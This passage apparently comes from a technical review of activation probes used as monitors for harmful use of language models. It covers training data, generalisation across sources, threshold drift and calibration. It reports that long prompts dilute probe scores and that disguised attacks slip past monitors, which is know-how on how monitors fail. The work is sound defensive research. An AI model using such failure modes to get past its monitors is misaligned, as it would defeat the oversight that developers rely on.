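| Attention | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 35.5 |
| Windowed | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 42.5 |
| Maximum | 0.0 | 1.1 | 82.1 | 38.5 |

Adding long prompts to the training data nearly eliminated the attention probe's misses on long attacks, but training took 22 times as much compute. The windowed probe missed almost as few without any long training prompts, because its design prevented the dilution. Neither change reduced misses on disguised attacks nearly as much.

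Kramár and colleagues saw little or no over-fitting on their validation data, even after 1,000 passes through the training set, so a stronger penalty would have had little variance to remove. This is only indirect evidence about penalties, because the comparisons in the table changed the data and the probe's design.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on far more data, about a million labelled passages from conversations in which a language model used software tools. The probe has about 350,000 weights and updates a running summary of the conversation at each token. Detection was still improving at the full size of the corpus. With 10,000 passages, the probe did about as well as a simpler probe that scored each token separately, but its ability to locate harmful passages improved more with additional data.

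The variety of the training data also mattered. Training on simulated computer systems transferred well to real ones within the same set of artificial attacks, but examples from actual use and outside vendors improved detection beyond that set. When Mishra and colleagues trained on a mixture of all four writing styles, AUROC rose by an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles and fell by at most about 0.03 on textbook prose.

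In this last case, the training data included the styles used in the test. A probe trained on data from many sources may still do poorly on a new one. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to judge learners' language proficiency from their essays, using nine collections in seven languages. On new essays from the same collections, agreement with the official levels averaged 0.587, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth, agreement fell to 0.379.

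The probes' lead over a model that used only essay, sentence and word lengths shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Neither larger language models nor nonlinear probes prevented the drop. Each collection had its own essay topics and rating practices, so a probe could learn to recognise the collection instead of the learner's ability. These probes were meant to measure ability, not detect harmful behaviour, but a monitor trained on a few collections of attacks could fail in the same way.

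### Why a fixed threshold fails when the ranking survives

A monitor flags texts that score above a threshold, and a domain shift can make that threshold wrong even when the probe still ranks texts well. Suppose the scores of harmless texts have mean 0 and those of harmful texts have mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of harmless texts and 91% of harmful ones. If a new writing style adds the same vector δ to every activation vector, every score changes by w·δ, where w is the probe's weight vector. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the same threshold now flags a different share of harmless and harmful texts.

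| Change in every score | AUROC | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 5% | 91% |
| +1 | 0.98 | 26% | 99% |
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.4% | 64% |

In the medical experiment, the probability threshold that best balanced detections against false alarms for Llama-3-8B was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial language. Many predictions were close to 0 or 1, so using these thresholds instead of 0.5 raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Even that gain is optimistic, because Mishra and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data.

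Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. On the test data, the monitor flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations overall, but the rate varied widely by source: 2.5% for artificial attack scenarios, 6.9% for actual use, and 9.6% and 19.3% (standard error 8.6 points) for two outside vendors. On a separate collection of harmless coding sessions, it flagged 0.56%. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular group of users will trigger false alarms.

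A threshold can also fail on long texts if the probe uses the highest token score. Suppose each harmless token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt with 100 tokens then triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time, while one with 90,000 tokens almost always does. Real token scores are not independent, but the maximum probe in the Gemini study showed a similar pattern, flagging 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82.1% of long ones.

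Resetting a threshold takes much less data than finding a better direction. To control false alarms, the developer needs only harmless texts from the new source, which are usually plentiful. An estimated false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 100 such texts and about 0.7 with 1,000. Estimating how many harmful texts the monitor will miss requires harmful examples from the same source.

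Correcting a probe's probabilities requires labelled examples of both kinds, and a flexible correction can over-fit when there are few of them. Mishra and colleagues recalibrated each probe with 100 labelled examples. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, reduced the average calibration error from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it over-fitted.
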